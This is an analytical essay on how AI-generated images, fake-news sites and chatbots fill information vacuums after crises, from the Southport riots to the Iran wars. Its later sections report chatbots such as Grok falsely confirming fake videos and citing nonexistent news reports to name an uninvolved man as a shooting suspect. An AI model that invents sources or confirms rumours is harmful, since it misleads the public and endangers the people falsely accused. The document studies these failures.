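Studies disagree about whether fake videos have more effect than fake text. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that deepfakes were about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. The deepfakes convinced more than 40% of a representative American sample that an invented scandal was real, and they hurt the target's reputation about as much as other fake news did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive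 than other fake news, research finds*. But *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that fake videos of a scandal damaged reputations while text-only fakes did not. Dan used several different messages, so the result is less likely to depend on one unusually good video. Neither study settles the question for crises, because a viewer's opinion of a politician can affect whether a scandal seems plausible.

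AI-generated pictures can even weaken the message they accompany. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* tested 1,494 Americans' responses to a text-only appeal and to the same appeal with a realistic picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. It mainly found that such pictures reduce support when people suspect that AI made them. In the displacement model, this is the case where a fake has less effect than the material it replaces.

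As AI video generators improve, people should become less likely to suspect that a video is fake. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested videos from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, on 973 Americans in November 2025. Each person judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. They were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overconfident people were also more willing to share the videos. This does not show that overconfidence causes sharing, and most people were not eager to share, with an average willingness of 2.4 out of 7.

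Some evidence suggests that realism itself increases belief. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) reports a study in which 212 Americans rated AI images and the false headlines attached to them on scales from 0 to 10. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in the headline, and each extra point for how well the image supported the headline was associated with 0.29 points more. But every image had its own headline, so a plausible headline could have made its image seem more realistic. The study also had no group that saw the headlines alone.

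*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) varied the quality of a synthetic video. Of the 162 people who saw the clear version, 22 thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 126 of the 171 who saw a less clear one. Yet the lower quality made people only slightly more doubtful of the video's message, whose average credibility was 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for the clear version.

Labels provide an indirect estimate of how much a picture's apparent authenticity adds to its effect. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer from the middle of the unlabeled group to about the 40th percentile. Willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. These modest effects could overstate the contribution of apparent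 authenticity if the label made people doubt the claim as well as the picture, or understate it because some people probably missed or ignored the label.

These experiments give no good reason to assume that AI pictures are much more convincing than recycled footage. AI content made with 2023 tools was probably about as convincing. Newer AI video may be more so, but studies of it mostly measure whether people can recognize it rather than how convincing it is. None of these studies recreates the wait for news after an attack, so they provide little evidence of how the effect changes when people have no other information.

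### What would tell the three accounts apart

AI's share of false content will probably keep rising as generators get better and cheaper, and all three accounts are compatible with that. They differ in what should happen to everything else:

| Observation | Supply account | Demand account | Interaction account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total views of false material after a better generator comes out | Rise in most crises | Hardly change | Rise mainly where news is missing |
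| Views of recycled footage as synthetic views increase | Stay about the same | Fall by about as much | Fall where news is plentiful, but much less where it is missing |
| Spread of fakes once confirmed news arrives | Continues while people keep making new ones | Falls along with other rumors, if the news answers what people wanted to know | Falls, and the fakes that remain mostly replace other falsehoods |
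| Extra belief from an AI picture, compared with recycled footage | Large with or without reliable news | Small with or without reliable news | Large only without reliable news |

The first row requires a change in supply unrelated to any particular crisis, and the release of a new image generator is a good candidate. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues cite research that found a spike in AI-generated images on X after a new version of Midjourney came out in March 2023. The spike shows that supply rose in response to the tool, but not whether people saw more falsehood in total, because nobody counted the recycled pictures that the new ones may have replaced.

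Researchers would therefore need hourly view counts for real, recycled and synthetic material from the same crisis, along with the times at which officials answered each question. They would need these data for several crises before and after a release, including some with good news coverage and some with very little. Comparing a well-covered flood with a wartime blackout is risky because the war also brings propagandists and censors. Comparing questions within one crisis is safer. For example, officials might take ten minutes to say whether a school is open but a week to say who started the fire.

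An experiment could test the last row by giving half the participants a reliable bulletin, then showing each participant a claim with an AI picture, recycled footage or no picture. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) used part of this design. It paired true and false claims with human-made and AI images, and varied whether the images had AI labels, but not how much reliable news people had.

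Displacement is harder to measure, because in most experiments researchers decide what participants look at. Participants would need a realistic feed where they could choose what to open. If researchers removed the AI-generated items from the feeds of a random half of participants, what that half opened instead would show what those items displace.

Simon and Altay describe a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that removed political ads from users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or political knowledge. A platform could similarly remove synthetic pictures from some users' feeds during a crisis, then survey both groups the next day about what they believed had happened. But it would have to recognize the fakes within minutes and explain why it had left them in everyone else's feeds.

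## Comparing crises in which reliable information came early, late or not at all

Until a platform runs such an experiment, the nearest substitute is to compare real crises in which officials answered people's questions at different speeds. Two attacks in north-west England, ten months apart, make a good pair because Merseyside Police handled both. Riots followed the first attack but not the second.

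### Southport and the false name

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a Taylor Swift-themed dance class for children in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool, killing three girls and injuring ten other people. The police did not name him, because the law protects the anonymity of suspects under 18 and publicity could have damaged the trial. According to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025), they did say at the time that he was 17, was born in Cardiff and came from Banks, a Lancashire village.

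Other people soon supplied more. An X account called Europe Invasion wrote that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant". ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, traces the false name that followed to another X user. This user shared a screenshot of a LinkedIn post in which a man who said two of his children had been at the class called the attacker a migrant. The user then added an invented name and claimed that the attacker had arrived by boat the previous year and was on an "MI6 watch list". (MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, while MI5 deals with terrorism in Britain.)

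At midday on 30 July, the police said that the name circulating online for the Southport attacker was false. ISD counted more than 30,000 mentions of it on X by 3 pm, from over 18,000 accounts. That averages fewer than two mentions per account, so a few prolific posters cannot explain the total. X listed the name as a trending topic, and TikTok was still suggesting it to people who searched for "Southport" about nine hours after the police denial. That evening a crowd attacked the local mosque and fought the police, injuring more than 50 officers.

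*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) quotes a parliamentary inquiry that concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". Some reliable information was available, however. The suspect was known to have been born in Cardiff, which contradicted the claim that he had come to Britain by boat the year before, and the police had rejected the false name hours before the riot. But they had not addressed his ethnicity, religion or motive.

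Officials named him as Axel Rudakubana on 1 August, three days after the attack, when a judge lifted the reporting restrictions. BBC's *Inadequate information released after Southport attack by authorities, says terror law reviewer* reports that police had by then found part of an al-Qaeda training manual on one of his computers, but announced this only about three months later. The question of his motive therefore stayed open long after he was named.

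Naming the suspect did not end the violence. Rioting spread to other towns, and on 4 August a crowd attacked a hotel near Rotherham that housed asylum seekers. The false story may have had its effect on the first day, by bringing together people who then kept rioting without it. Or the anger at immigration may never have depended on the suspect's name. The first target was a mosque, which suggests that the story mattered at the start, because a mosque makes little sense as a target unless people thought the attacker was Muslim.

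The later attacks seem to reflect more of the emotional kind of demand, which confirmed news does not satisfy. An essay in the London Review of Books, whose author interviewed dozens of the rioters, gives an example of this demand. Before a far-right rally in London the following year, people shared an AI-generated video of Elon Musk urging white Britons to "fight back". Commenters knew it was fake, but one wrote that this did not matter because the video described what was happening in Britain.

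### What AI contributed at Southport

*Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes AI-generated songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, and pictures of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. It dates several such items to the first 24 hours.

The songs and pictures expressed a feeling, and some of them encouraged violence. None of them was evidence about the suspect, since a song cannot show who carried out a stabbing and a cartoon of a chase is not presented as a photograph. They could have made the riots worse without persuading anyone of anything false, and experiments on belief would not detect that effect.

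Stockwell calls the website Channel3Now an AI-driven news aggregator and writes that it originally published the false information about the suspect. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, gives the same account. But ISD's investigation found the name in an earlier X post, which Channel3Now then copied into an article. ISD's version is more convincing because it identifies the earlier post and the claims in it. On that evidence, a person invented the story, or at least posted it first, and the site repackaged it.

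Repackaging the claim as an article still helped it spread, because an article looks more like reporting than a stranger's post does. Accounts such as End Wokeness, with 2.8 million followers, cited the article. Somebody had set up the site through a service that sells AI content to people who want a passive income, and humans apparently did little editing. AI made the site cheaper to run, but a person can copy a name from X into an article in a few minutes, and there is no sign that AI made this falsehood possible.

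It is harder to say how many people saw the AI pictures. In *The Weaponisation of AI*, Buarque (2025) studied 388 posts that a large anti-Muslim account on X made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. Buarque and an assistant each found 39 AI-generated images of racist conspiracy theories in them, and these posts averaged 1.14 million views. Buarque concludes that AI images can make content much more likely to go viral.

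The article does not give average views for the other 349 posts, so it cannot support that conclusion alone. According to Stockwell's submission, violent, xenophobic AI material was three times as likely as non-synthetic content to be viewed during the riots. If that means it got three times as many views on average, and the same was true for this account, then the AI images, which were 10% of its posts, drew about 25% of its views.

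Even this would not show that AI was the reason. The account may have used AI pictures for its most provocative posts, which would have done well anyway. An article from the LSE, the London university where Buarque teaches, reports that X amplified posts picturing racist conspiracy theories about 30% more than other content, possibly because of their subject rather than their use of AI. Buarque's sample also starts 25 days before the attack, so some of the views are unrelated to Southport.

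Automated accounts also added to the number of posts. In a report by BreakingNews.ie, the senior police officer Matt Jukes describes "tremendous spikes" around midnight as bots, some of which may have been in Russia, began repeating hateful or false messages. Bots can spread a sentence typed by a person as easily as an AI-generated song, so this distribution problem does not depend on synthetic media.

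The riots could therefore have happened in much the same way without synthetic media. Some songs and pictures would have been missing, but the false name, the X posts and the protest announcements would still have circulated. This favors the demand account, although nobody measured how the songs and pictures affected people who were already angry.

### Liverpool and the early description

At 6 pm on 26 May 2025, a man drove a car into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade. Almost 80 people were hurt, according to Gwyn Jones (2025) in *How the Liverpool car-ramming sparked a wave of online misinformation*. Eastern Eye's *Why Merseyside Police shared Liverpool crash suspect’s ethnicity early* reports that less than two hours later, at 7:53 pm, police said they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. They ruled out terrorism shortly afterwards.

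Paul Doyle's name became public when prosecutors charged him on 29 May, three days after the crash. Officials also took three days to name Rudakubana. The two cases therefore differ in how early the police gave a description that addressed the rumor, rather than in when the public learned a name.

No riot followed. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the part of the Alan Turing Institute where Stockwell works, credits the speed of the police statement. The Guardian reports that CETaS also credited local councillors, emergency services and community leaders, who all repeated the same facts. People who distrust the police might believe one of these other sources.

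The early description did not stop the falsehoods. Gwyn Jones found a post from 21:46 that rejected the reports of a 53-year-old white man and offered a screenshot of the "real" driver, who was young and "definitely not white". The screenshot came from a TikTok video of a man joking around at the parade in a policeman's hat. A second video showed officers struggling with a man on the street where the crash happened. People said that this man was the 53-year-old, and that the police had arrested him for something else and were hiding the driver.

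Both accusations were false, although the videos were genuine. The police description contradicted the first rumor, but the second rumor depended on that description, because without it nobody would have been looking for a 53-year-old white man.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules on platforms, tried to measure the result in its report *Fuelling Hate*. It identified 55 false or misleading posts about the driver on X, with 29 million views. The credible posts it examined had 24.7 million views, 17.9 million for news sites and 6.8 million for officials. Only two of the 55 false or misleading posts carried a user-written note correcting them.

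The figures show that false posts averaged more than half a million views each even though an answer came within two hours. They do not show that more people saw falsehoods than facts, because the researchers counted the two differently. They looked for false claims from any account among the 1,000 most-viewed posts that their search found, but counted credible posts only from six news sites and four official accounts. Both counts would have left out a football fan with a million followers who repeated the police statement, as well as anyone watching television.

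Stockwell reports that 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to make money from engagement. Stockwell does not name the study behind this figure or say how it identified the accounts. The figure counts speculation rather than views, so these accounts could have made up more or less than 40% of what people saw. They also may not have used AI, since a person can run a fake account by hand. If the figure is right, the other 60% of the speculation came from accounts that the study did not class as inauthentic.

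### Why Liverpool is not a fair test of Southport

It is tempting to conclude that an early description prevented a second round of riots. Several other differences could explain the same outcome:

- **The answer itself.** A white British suspect contradicted the rumor about an immigrant completely. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* notes that Rudakubana was born in Britain to parents reportedly from Rwanda. An early statement with those facts would have disproved the story about the boat, but it might not have calmed people who were hostile to immigrants' children as well.
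- **The victims.** Rudakubana killed three young girls, while nobody died in Liverpool. The importance term in the law of rumor was surely higher at Southport.
- **The law.** Doyle was an adult, so the police had fewer restrictions to work around.
- **The footage.** Thousands of people had their phones out at the parade. The Southport attack took place inside a dance studio, with no comparable crowd of people filming.
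- **The previous summer.** By May 2025 the police had studied their mistakes, and the courts had jailed many of the Southport rioters. BreakingNews.ie gives a total of 1,590 arrests over the 2024 disorder. Anyone thinking of attacking a mosque in Liverpool knew what had happened to the last people who tried.

The first difference matters most for anyone planning to copy what Merseyside Police did. If a force announces a suspect's ethnicity only when doing so would reassure the public, then after a few such cases people will learn to take a missing description as evidence for the rumor.

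Releasing information quickly probably did help in Liverpool, because it is hard to organize a march against immigrants over a crime once people know that a white local man committed it. False stories still spread widely in both cities, so the comparison suggests only that early news can keep people from acting on rumors, not that it stops them from spreading. The comparison offers little evidence for or against an effect of synthetic media, since the false claims about the two suspects relied on text and real footage. Testing the interaction account requires a crisis in which people presented synthetic media as a record of what was happening.

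### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The Iranian government restricted internet access and, from 18 June, cut nearly all connections to the outside world for several days. People in Tehran could still watch state television and use messaging apps on the country's internal network, and some had satellite dishes or could reach relatives by telephone. But most could not read foreign news sites, compare accounts from other cities or open the evacuation warnings that the Israeli military posted in Persian on social media. Those warnings were among the most relevant sources for families who had to decide quickly whether to leave their district.

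According to Stockwell's submission, the vast majority of the AI content exaggerated the military strength of one side or the other to influence opinion about who was winning. Fake pictures showed wrecked Israeli F-35 fighter jets and dozens of missiles falling on Israeli cities. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes with a verse from the Quran, and it drew more than 6 million views. Supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran as a sign that Iranians were turning against their government.

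One fake came much closer to filling a gap in the news. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. People abroad wanted to know how the strike had gone, but little independent footage was coming out. Israel's foreign minister shared a short AI-generated video that appeared to show a precise strike blowing apart the entrance gates. The video was false on the most important point, because the real attack did far more damage and killed civilians.

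This is roughly what the interaction account predicts, but a blackout keeps fakes out of a country as well as news. Iranians without a connection could not easily have seen Khamenei's post or the Evin clip on X, so most of the views presumably came from outside Iran. There were two vacuums, because people inside Iran urgently needed news but had limited access to pictures from abroad, whether real or synthetic, while people outside had a less urgent wish to see the war and could find plenty of fakes but very little real footage from Iran.

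The harm therefore differed inside and outside Iran. Inside, the missing evacuation warnings could have cost lives even without AI-generated images. Outside, the likely harm was a distorted picture of the war, including of what happened to the people at Evin. Stockwell also warns about fakes involving other countries. In one, Pakistan's defense minister appeared to say that Islamabad had warned Tehran of the attack in advance. Others contained the claim that Nigeria was sending troops to Israel. These fakes did not spread widely, but they might have complicated efforts to contain the war if they had.

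Israelis could use the internet, but restrictions on showing where missiles had landed created an information vacuum for them too. Stockwell suggests that AI videos of strikes on Israeli cities added to people's uncertainty about which areas were safe, especially when X's chatbot Grok told them the videos were real. This is plausible, but Stockwell gives no example of someone who went to the wrong place because of the videos.

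If a lack of real footage drove the spread of the fakes, they should have become less popular as Iranians came back online. But a ceasefire took hold on 24 June, at about the time connections were recovering, and interest in the war would have fallen then anyway. Even a perfect record of views could not easily distinguish the effect of better news from that of the ceasefire.

### The 2026 war and payment for views

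The war that began on 28 February 2026 produced far more synthetic material, or at least far more that people noticed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported hundreds of millions of views for fabricated videos, generated battlefield scenes and suspected synthetic satellite images. The article attributes misleading stories to states, political groups and opportunistic online networks.

A lack of reliable information helps explain why some fakes spread, such as fake satellite images, since hardly anyone can check what a military base looked like that morning. It is a poor explanation for others. The AI video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing drew millions of views, although people across a city of several million could see that the tower was still standing. Most viewers probably watched because the video was astonishing and appeared in their feeds, not because they were waiting to find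 out whether the tower had collapsed.

Money gave people a reason to keep making such videos. X pays creators in its revenue-sharing program according to the engagement their posts attract. A fake video of a collapsing skyscraper earns as much per view as real footage and costs almost nothing to produce, so its creator does not need a political motive. The same incentive appears in both British cases, in the passive-income service behind Channel3Now and in the accounts that speculated about the Liverpool driver.

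How many of the views came from missing news and how many from payment? The view counts don't separate the two, and there is a deeper problem with dividing them up. Payment mainly affects how many fakes people post, while missing news mainly affects how many views each fake gets. The total is the product of the two. In this invented example, payment raises the number of fakes from 400 to 1,000, and missing news raises the average views from 20,000 to 50,000:

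| | News plentiful | News missing |
|---|---|---|
| Creators not paid | 8 million views | 20 million views |
| Creators paid | 20 million views | 50 million views |

Stopping the payments would remove 30 million of the 50 million views at the bottom right, or 60%, and so would supplying the missing news. The two shares add up to 120% because 18 million of the views exist only when both conditions hold. In such a case, the question of whether missing news or greed was "really" responsible has no answer, but it is still possible to ask how much each remedy would achieve.

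X tried one of these remedies in early March 2026, when it announced that creators who posted videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. This kind of change in supply could help distinguish the three explanations, because the rule changed what creators earned from fakes without giving anyone more news about the war.

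The rule is narrow. A creator who labels a video keeps the money, although the label may disappear when others copy the clip, as happened with the picture of the couple at République. Posting old missile footage as new does not break the rule. Accounts outside the program, including government-run ones, have no revenue to lose. X relies partly on user-written notes to find offenders, but only two of the 55 false posts in the Liverpool case had one.

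The rule is still informative because it exempts recycled footage, and X has the data to check how creators responded. If they switched to old videos and drew about as many views, AI videos had been taking the place of other falsehoods, as the demand account holds. If their total views fell, the AI videos had been attracting views that old footage could not.

Without that test, the best reading is that payment contributed more to the spectacular fakes, such as the falling tower, while a lack of news contributed more to fakes about places that outsiders could not see. The spectacular fakes probably include many of the most-viewed videos, but they may have done less harm per view, since a person in Dubai could disprove the tower's collapse in seconds.

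### A burning sign among real fires

The Burj Khalifa video resembles an earlier case in which news was even easier to get. The wildfires that started around Los Angeles on 7 January 2025 killed about 30 people and destroyed thousands of buildings. Television helicopters filmed them for days, and residents posted videos of their own streets. People still shared AI-generated images of the Hollywood sign in flames, although the sign never caught fire.

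The demand account doesn't explain this case well. People wanted pictures of the fires, but they already had more genuine ones than they could watch, and many of those showed terrible scenes. The fakes found an audience because they showed something that no real picture did. Old footage would also have been a poor substitute, since there was little of that sign burning outside disaster films.

On the evening of 8 January, a fire broke out in the Hollywood Hills and forced people nearby to leave. A defender of the demand account can point out that, for a few hours, someone in another country might reasonably have wondered whether the Hollywood sign was safe. But the answer was available to anyone who looked, because much of the city can see the sign and public webcams point at it.

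The pictures seem to have had few practical consequences. They probably alarmed some people, and they may have drawn attention away from evacuation notices. The interaction account predicts this small effect, since residents had better sources for any decision they faced, but it does not explain why the images spread so widely. The supply account explains that better, because people share striking pictures and somebody had made one of a famous landmark.

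### A fake that created its own vacuum

Nobody was asking about an explosion at the Pentagon until an AI-generated photograph of black smoke beside a building appeared on social media on the morning of 22 May 2023. Accounts with verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. American share prices fell by a fraction of a percent and recovered within minutes. Later that morning, the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

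The demand account cannot explain how this started. For some minutes there was a real information vacuum, in which traders had a question that no official had addressed. But they had that question only because of the fake picture, which then served as the main evidence for the answer.

Prices recovered before the fire department denied the explosion, which suggests that many traders did not need an official statement. They could infer that there had been no explosion because no other photographs appeared. The Pentagon stands next to busy roads in a region full of journalists, so other people would have photographed a real explosion almost at once.

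Some arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose a trader who sees the picture thinks there is a 50% chance that the explosion is real. A real one would have a 99% chance of producing another photograph within ten minutes, and a fake one would produce none. After ten minutes without a second photograph, the chance that the explosion is real is:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%

Now suppose the picture shows an explosion in Tehran during the blackout, where a real one has only a 10% chance of producing a second photograph that reaches the outside world. After the same ten minutes, the chance is:

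(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The trader has learned almost nothing by waiting. The interaction account therefore has a mechanism that does not depend on people being frightened or careless. Where news flows freely, a lack of corroborating reports is strong evidence that an image is fake, so even a convincing fake does not last long. In a blackout, careful people do not have this check. It could also weaken in well-covered places, because someone with an image generator can now produce a second photograph showing the same smoke from another angle.

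Even in a country with excellent news, however, a short-lived fake about a dam, a school or a missile launch could, like the Pentagon image, do its damage before the lack of news reports became evidence against it.

### The cases side by side

These six crises are a biased sample, because people remember them for something that went wrong or for a fake that became famous. An attack after which the police said nothing for three days and nobody rioted would not be included. The table's last column is a judgment about the main effect in each case, and several cases have features that fit a different explanation.

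| Case | Length of the vacuum | Role of AI | Observed harm | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southport, 2024 | Three days for the suspect's name, about three months for some evidence bearing on motive | Hostile songs and images, and a cheap website that repeated a name from X | Riots, attacks on a mosque and asylum seekers' housing, injured police | Demand |
| Liverpool, 2025 | Under two hours for a description, three days for a name | No AI images in the main false claims, which used real footage | False accusations against two men, but no riots | Demand, though false claims outlasted the early answer |
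| Iran war, June 2025 | Several days of near-total blackout | Exaggerated victories and a sanitized video of the Evin strike | A distorted view of the war abroad, with no measured effect on events | Interaction, for viewers outside Iran |
| Iran war, 2026 | Seconds for the Burj Khalifa, much longer for places outsiders could not see | Large numbers of fakes, some from creators paid for views | Widespread false impressions, with no measured effect on events | Supply for the spectacles, interaction for the unseen places |
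| Hollywood sign, January 2025 | A few hours at most | Invented a scene that no camera had recorded | Probably some needless alarm | Supply for the spread, interaction for the small harm |
| Pentagon, May 2023 | None before the image, then minutes | Started the rumor and supplied its evidence | A brief fall in share prices | Supply |

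## Checking what AI chatbots and image tools do with unanswered questions

Chatbots give AI a second way to fill an information vacuum. Traders who saw the fake Pentagon picture in 2023 had to wait for a second photograph or an official statement. Someone who sees such a picture today can ask a chatbot whether the explosion happened and get a reply within seconds. The picture of the robbed couple reached people who had not asked for it, while a chatbot answers a person's exact question, even when nobody knows the answer yet.

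*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news every week. Use was growing quickly, so today's figures are probably higher.

### From a question to a confident wrong answer

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the smoke from the warehouse fire is poisonous. The reply comes out of four steps:

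1. The language model behind the chatbot learned from text that its makers collected months earlier, so it contains nothing about the fire.
2. Software decides whether to search the web. Searches cost money and time, so chatbots don't run one for every question.
3. A search returns whatever exists an hour into the fire, perhaps a neighbor's guess, an article about a different warehouse and a post by someone who wants views.
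4. The model turns this material into a fluent reply, which reads much like its reply to a question that chemists settled a century ago.

The process can fail at the second step even when good reporting exists. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that when the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen". Two days after the raid, Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the different answers to the software's inconsistency about when it searches.

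The third step fails when a search runs into a data void. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described this problem in search engines years before chatbots could search the web. Golebiewski and boyd explain that most data voids do no harm until an event makes many people search for the same term. Nieman Lab (2019) lists the five types in their later report, one of which is breaking news, where people tailor misleading material to a suddenly popular term. For example, before the Southport attack, nobody had a reason to search for the name that was later invented for the attacker. Until the police rejected that name, a search for it would have found mainly the rumor.

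A person who sees three obscure links on a results page can tell that little is known, but a chatbot's paragraph can hide this unless it includes a warning. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, by which time they were searching the live web. Over the same period, the share of replies that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the chatbots had become more likely to amplify falsehoods during breaking news.

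The extra answers would explain the whole rise in wrong answers if the chatbots got about 55% of the questions they used to decline wrong (17 percentage points out of 31). That is possible, since they had probably declined the hardest ones. But searching the web may also have caused them to give false answers to questions they used to get right.

### More than 300 replies about one airport

X's chatbot Grok replies in public, which makes this process unusually easy to study. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American policy group, covers the first three days of the June 2025 war. The researchers used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict from about 450,000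 that Grok had published.

Almost half of the posts about the conflict concerned misinformation and verification. Questions to a chatbot may therefore be a useful gauge of demand for information, which is otherwise hard to measure in the first hours of a crisis. The gauge is rough because it covers only X users, some of whom tag Grok to win an argument.

One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him. Users still tagged Grok 353 times under the video, and it replied 312 times. Some replies confirmed the damage and others denied it, sometimes within the same minute. In different replies, Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it cited text that did not appear in the video.

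Before X displayed a user-written note identifying the video as fake, 31% of the replies falsely confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of being wrong, ten people asking would have had a 98% chance of getting at least one false confirmation among them. Anyone who wanted to believe in the strike could then share a false confirmation and ignore the other replies.

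The note appeared at about 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times, and its accuracy improved, although some later replies still treated the video as real.

Accurate news reports did not always keep Grok from misidentifying AI-generated videos. When users asked about another such video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, several of Grok's replies relied on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and said the video appeared real. Those reports covered actual events in the war but did not establish where the video came from.

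Grok could also leave a claim unresolved. An old April Fool's joke resurfaced as a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok said it could not verify the claim. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was similarly cautious, saying it could not tell whether war images were authentic. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the war between Iran and Israel, but attributed it to the wrong military operation.

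### An airport in Khartoum and a banker in Toronto

A month before that war, India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* reports that Grok identified old footage of Khartoum airport, in Sudan, as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Grok also said footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response to Indian strikes.

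Several X users had also shared the Khartoum video as footage of Nur Khan. The fact-checking site Alt News spotted the word "Sudan" on the tail of a plane and traced the clip to an Instagram post from March 2025. Recycled footage had filled the vacuum without an image generator, as the demand account predicts. The chatbot confirmed the false caption when people tried to check it.

AI chatbots can spread false accusations against uninvolved people, as reportedly happened after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was fatally shot at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Late the next afternoon, the authorities still had nobody in custody and had not named a suspect, according to Abels, Briceño and Tuquero (2025). An X account posing as a Fox television station in Reno had meanwhile identified the suspect as Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the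 time of the shooting, and posted his photograph. Grok then repeated the claim, according to Futurism, which draws on The New York Times.

Grok also strengthened the rumor about Mallinson. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes a Grok reply that named him as the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", but no such reports existed. After the Boston bombing, the accusation against Sunil Tripathi surged when two people falsely wrote that the police had named him. Grok likewise falsely cited trusted sources, in reply to a user who was trying to find out whether the Mallinson rumor was true.

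It is unknown how far Grok's replies spread Mallinson's name. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect, far fewer than the rumors people posted themselves. It also found a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok claimed that Kirk was alive. Google's AI summary identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for, but the error was gone by the next morning.

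People can also use a chatbot's mistake as evidence for another rumor. NewsGuard reports that pro-Kremlin sources claimed Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies, and cited as proof a Google AI summary containing the false claim that he was added in 2024.

### Sharpening a photograph of the suspect

On 11 September 2025 the FBI published security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" and asked the public for help. Only one of all the pictures it released showed his face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses. In Boston in 2013, people had compared similarly poor pictures with photographs of men they suspected. This time they could also ask an image tool to make the face clearer.

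PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes several X users who asked Grok to do this. The results showed a different person. The American flag and apparent eagle on his shirt became a white patch of random shapes, and one further request made him look like Maduro. DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) found a watch on a previously bare wrist, a meaningless symbol on the cap and an extra person in the background.

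AI tools that enhance blurry photographs invent detail because the photographs don't contain the detail people want. If a face occupies 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 in total) and the user wants a version of 400 by 400 (160,000), the original supplies only one pixel for every hundred in the new picture.

The missing pixels cannot be calculated from the ones that remain. If a camera records one gray pixel where a better camera would have recorded four, that pixel is roughly the average of the four. An average brightness of 100 could come from four pixels of 100, which might be smooth skin, or from pixels of 40, 160, 40 and 160, which might be the edge of a scar. Many different faces would therefore produce the same blurry picture.

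An image generator fills in missing detail with patterns common in its training pictures, but a nose typical of other men is not evidence of what this man's nose looks like. A sharpened face could be wrong even if it matches the original perfectly when shrunk back down, because other faces would match too. Grok's versions failed even to match the original, because they changed the shirt. Specialists can sometimes recover real detail by combining several frames of a video, because each frame adds information, whereas asking a generator to improve a single image adds none.

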